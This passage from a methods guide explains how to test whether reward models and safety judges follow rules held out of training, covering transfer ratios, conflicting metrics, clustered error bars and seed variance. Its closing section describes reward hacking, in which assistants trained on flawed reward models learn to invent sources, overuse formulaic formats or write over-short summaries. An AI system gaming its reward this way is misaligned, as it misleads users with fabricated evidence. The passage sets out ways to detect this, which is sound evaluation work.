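But steerability counts changes in either direction, so a higher figure isn't always better. Under the first variant, neutral labels raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) from 57.5% to 68.1%, about the same as under the base policy. Under the stricter variant, balanced accuracy rose only from 54.1% to 55.9%. When the judges assessed a chatbot's answers as well as the requests, neutral labels lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. Most of the judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be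 easier to steer.

A developer can look for the same pattern in a reward model by comparing an ordinary rule, its opposite and an arbitrary rule. Suppose the margin moves in the required direction by 2.0 points for "every figure must have a source", by 0.3 for "do not name sources", and by 1.8 for "prefer the answer that mentions a colour". The model can follow a new rule, but its existing preference for sources weakens the effect of a rule against them. The neutral test, in which the model sorts answers into groups 1 and 2 instead of naming the better one, works only for reward models that output a label, because a scalar model's output has no label to change.

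### The transfer ratio

The same gain can be large for one rule and small for another, depending on how much there was to learn. The transfer ratio expresses the held-out model's gain as a share of the reference's:

transfer ratio = (H − B) / (F − B)

The ratio (H − B) / (F − B) measures partial success, where H is the held-out model's reward shift on the withheld rule, B is the starting model's, and F is the fully trained reference's. Suppose these are 1.5, 0.6 and 3.0. The ratio is then 0.9 / 2.4, or 0.375, so training on the other 11 rules gave the model 37.5% of the increase that training on all 12 would have given it.

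A ratio of 0 means that training on the other rules didn't help the model follow this one, and a ratio of 1 means that the model did as well without training on the rule as with it. A negative ratio means that training on the other rules made the model worse at this one. The formula also works for accuracy. With invented scores of 68% for the starting model, 76% for the model trained without the rule and 92% for the model trained with it, the ratio is 8 / 24, or 0.33. Accuracy is the safer choice when the starting model answers in words and the other two output a number, because the models' shifts are then on different scales.

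The ratio becomes unstable when F is close to B. Suppose B is 0.6, F is 0.8 and H is 0.7, so the ratio is 0.5. If another training run puts H at 0.9, the ratio rises to 1.5, and if H comes out at 0.5, it drops to −0.5. An error in H changes the ratio by that error divided by F − B, which in this example is five times the error. Errors in F and B make the ratio even less reliable.

A small F − B can mean either that the starting model already followed the rule, so there was nothing to learn, or that the reference failed as well, because the rule is too hard or its labels are poor. The developer should therefore print H, B and F next to every ratio.

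Averaging ratios across rules lets one unstable ratio dominate. For example, if the held-out model gains 0.9, 1.2 and 0.5 on three rules and the reference gains 2.4, 2.0 and 0.2, the ratios are 0.375, 0.6 and 2.5. Their average is 1.16, which would suggest that withholding rules improved the model. Dividing the held-out model's total gain of 2.6 by the reference's total of 4.6 gives a more sensible 0.57.

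The ratio can't be calculated without a fully trained model's score as a reference. RewardAnything's ratio would be 0.91 if that model scored 83%, but 0.51 if it scored 92%.

### When the measures disagree

PolicyShiftGuard, the image classifier by Song and colleagues, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The table compares both sizes of the classifier with their starting models on the held-out policies. The last two columns give approximate shares calculated from accuracy and F1, which is possible because 500 of the 1,000 cases should be blocked.

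| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Violations blocked | Allowed cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 3B | 51.7 | 56.1 | 2.7 | 62% | 58% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 61.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 36% | 13% |
| Starting model, 7B | 50.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 7% | 5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 61% | 21% |

Training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's F1 but raised its accuracy and, by a wide margin, its Policy Shift Score, which counts a pair of policies only when the model is right under both. F1 gives no credit for correctly allowing an image, so a model that blocks everything scores 67 on this test, even though its accuracy is 50% and its Policy Shift Score is zero. The 3B model behaved somewhat like this before training. It blocked about 60% of the images whether or not the policy required it, and the violations it happened to catch raised its F1.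 After training, it blocked far fewer images and missed more violations, but a much larger share of its blocks were correct.

All three measures rose for the 7B model. Its starting model almost never blocked anything, which results in a very low F1, so blocking more often and blocking more accurately both raised the score. The final F1 of 67.0 is still no better than a model would get by blocking everything. Only accuracy and the Policy Shift Score show that PolicyShiftGuard-7B does more than block indiscriminately.

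The results by category explain more of the disagreement. The figures are accuracies on held-out policies, before and after training.

| Category | Cases | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 66 | 48.5 | 83.3 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Violence and hate | 169 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 76.9 |
| Regulated goods | 113 | 43.4 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 72.6 |
| Brands and copyright | 169 | 32.5 | 47.3 | 45.0 | 80.5 |
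| Culture and religion | 255 | 49.0 | 73.3 | 45.5 | 80.8 |
| Privacy | 150 | 62.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 | 15.3 |
| Text in images | 78 | 43.6 | 71.8 | 65.4 | 75.6 |

The privacy cases include the reversed policy, which blocks every image *without* an identity document or bank card. The smaller (3B) model's score on these cases fell from 62.0% to 10.7%, while the larger model's rose from 4.7% to 15.3%. Both ended up failing, and their scores moved in opposite directions because they started at such different levels. All 150 privacy cases almost certainly call for blocking, since another model in the comparison, which never blocked an image correctly, got none of them right. If so, the 3B model's initial 62.0% only reflects how often it usually blocks.

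Without the privacy cases, the 3B model's F1 would be about 56 after training and 50 before, so this one policy accounts for the apparent decline. The privacy policy should also have no effect on the Policy Shift Score, because it is the only one of its kind in the held-out set, and no image can be allowed by one privacy policy and blocked by another. The rise in that score from 2.7 to 50.5 therefore doesn't show that the model failed on a whole category.

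### Why thousands of pairs can be one observation

Suppose the developer tests each of the 12 withheld rules on 1,000 pairs. The 12,000 verdicts show accurately how the models handle these 12 rules. But the developer wants to know how the models will handle the next rule, and has only 12 observations for that question. The developer would learn nothing more about a rule on tone by testing another 1,000 pairs on the sourcing rule.

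Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. If a model gets either all or none of the questions on a passage right, each passage counts as a single observation. On one such test, DROP, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34.

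A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how quickly the information shrinks:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of pairs per rule, and ρ measures how alike the results on one rule are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 1,000 pairs per rule and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is about 101, so the 12,000 verdicts give about as much information as 119 independent ones.

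Miller's correction for grouped questions isn't enough with so few rules. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that both the ordinary and the corrected error bars fail on small tests. It recommends Bayesian models, which can give each group its own level of difficulty.

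A cruder check needs no error bars. For each withheld rule, the developer notes whether the held-out model beat the starting model on the same pairs. If training on the other rules made no difference, each comparison would be like a coin toss. The chance of nine or more wins in 12 is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.073

This is the one-sided sign test. Nine wins out of twelve are not significant at the customary 0.05 level, while ten would be, with a p-value of 0.019. With four withheld families, even four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.0625, so a family-level experiment of this size can't reach significance. The sign test also ignores the size of each difference, so nine tiny gains and three large losses still count as nine wins.

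### Folds that share training data

The sign test treats the 12 folds as independent, but they aren't. Any two held-out models share ten training rules and started from the same language model. If one of those rules teaches the models a lot about evidence, it can raise the scores in many folds at once.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can correct for this in general. If each rule counts as one data point, their expression for the variance of the average becomes

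variance of the average = σ² / n + γ × (n − 1) / n

where n is the number of rules, σ² is the variance of a single fold's score, and γ is the covariance between two folds, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together. Adding rules shrinks the first term but hardly affects the second.

Suppose σ is 10 points, so σ² is 100, and γ is 20. With 12 rules, the variance of the average is 26.7 and the standard error is 5.2 points. A developer who estimates the standard error from the spread of the 12 scores will typically get about 2.6, half the true value. The spread measures only how the folds differ from each other, so a change that raises all 12 scores together doesn't affect it. The developer could detect such a change only by repeating the whole experiment with new rules. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, the error from ignoring the correlations between folds could be as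 large as the variance itself. Their theorem also assumes that the data points are a random sample, whereas the developer chose the 12 rules by hand.

A developer with 200 rules has more options, such as withholding a random 40, training on the rest, and repeating with a different 40. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) studied repeated random splits of ordinary datasets and found that extra splits kept helping for longer than the usual approximation predicts. On real data, 20 splits reduced the noise from limited test data as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger. Repeated splits make better use of the rules a developer has, but they can't show how the model would handle kinds of rule that are missing from the list.

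### Luck in training

Repeating a training run with another random seed can change the result more than the treatment under study does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per version. Their model wasn't a reward model, and three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Still, in the invented example, the held-out model's eight-point lead over the starting model could be mostly luck if it comes from a single run.

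Stable scores across seeds on familiar rules don't guarantee stable scores on a withheld rule. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes, varying only the seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On test data like the training data, accuracy varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. On other data the models diverged. When two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. The preference data only partly determined how the models judged unfamiliar answers, and the seed also mattered. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) also reports that variation between seeds grows as the test data moves further from the training data. The developer therefore has to measure the spread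 between seeds on the withheld rule itself.

### What to report

An average over folds can hide a complete failure on one rule, as it did for PolicyShiftGuard on the privacy policy. The developer should publish a row for every withheld rule. Each row should give the results of the starting model, the held-out model and the reference, the lowest and highest result across seeds, and how often the closest training rule picks the same winner. The last figure helps readers judge whether leakage explains why some folds did better than others.

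The worst fold is worth reporting separately from the average, because a customer whose rule resembles it will get that performance. But its low score may be partly chance. Even if all 12 rules were equally easy, random variation between training runs with a standard deviation of four points would put the worst of 12 single runs about 6.5 points below the average. Retraining the worst fold with new seeds takes little compute, so it makes sense to do that before trying to explain the score. If the score recovers, the first result was probably bad luck.

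Retesting one trained model, as Song and colleagues did for their error bars, doesn't measure the spread between training runs.

### What a pass does not cover

Suppose the held-out models follow 11 of the 12 rules almost as well as the reference does. That would be good evidence that reward models can follow new rules from the four known families, but much weaker evidence for rules from a fifth family, because every held-out model was still trained on two other rules from the same family as its missing rule.

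The folds also don't test the model that the developer will use. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that cross-validation estimates how well a training procedure does on average over possible training sets. The developer trains the finished reward model in one further run on all 12 rules, and if that run were as unlucky as Kirouane and Petrocheilos's second one, the fold results would not show it. Keeping two or three extra rules out of every run, including the last, lets the developer test the finished model directly.

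The largest gap is between scoring answers and training an assistant on the scores. Training pushes the assistant towards whatever the reward model overrates, so its answers soon stop resembling the test pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data agreed less and less about an assistant's answers as its training went on. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models shared some errors. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. The reward models in the study had at most 3 billion parameters. Newer ones may be more robust, but testing them on fixed pairs can't show whether they are.

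Under the sourcing rule, the danger is invented sources. A reward model that raises the score of any answer containing "according to the city's traffic survey" would pass every test in which the surveys are real, but an assistant trained on its scores could learn to attach a made-up survey to each figure.

A held-out reward model that does well on test pairs may still fail when used to train an assistant. Developers can check for this without training one. They have a language model write 64 answers to each prompt, then have the held-out model use the withheld rule to pick the best of the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. People then check the sources in the chosen answers. If the reward keeps rising with more answers while the share of genuine sources stalls or falls, the model's success on test pairs won't carry over to training. Repeating the check with the reference model shows whether withholding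 the rule made the problem worse.
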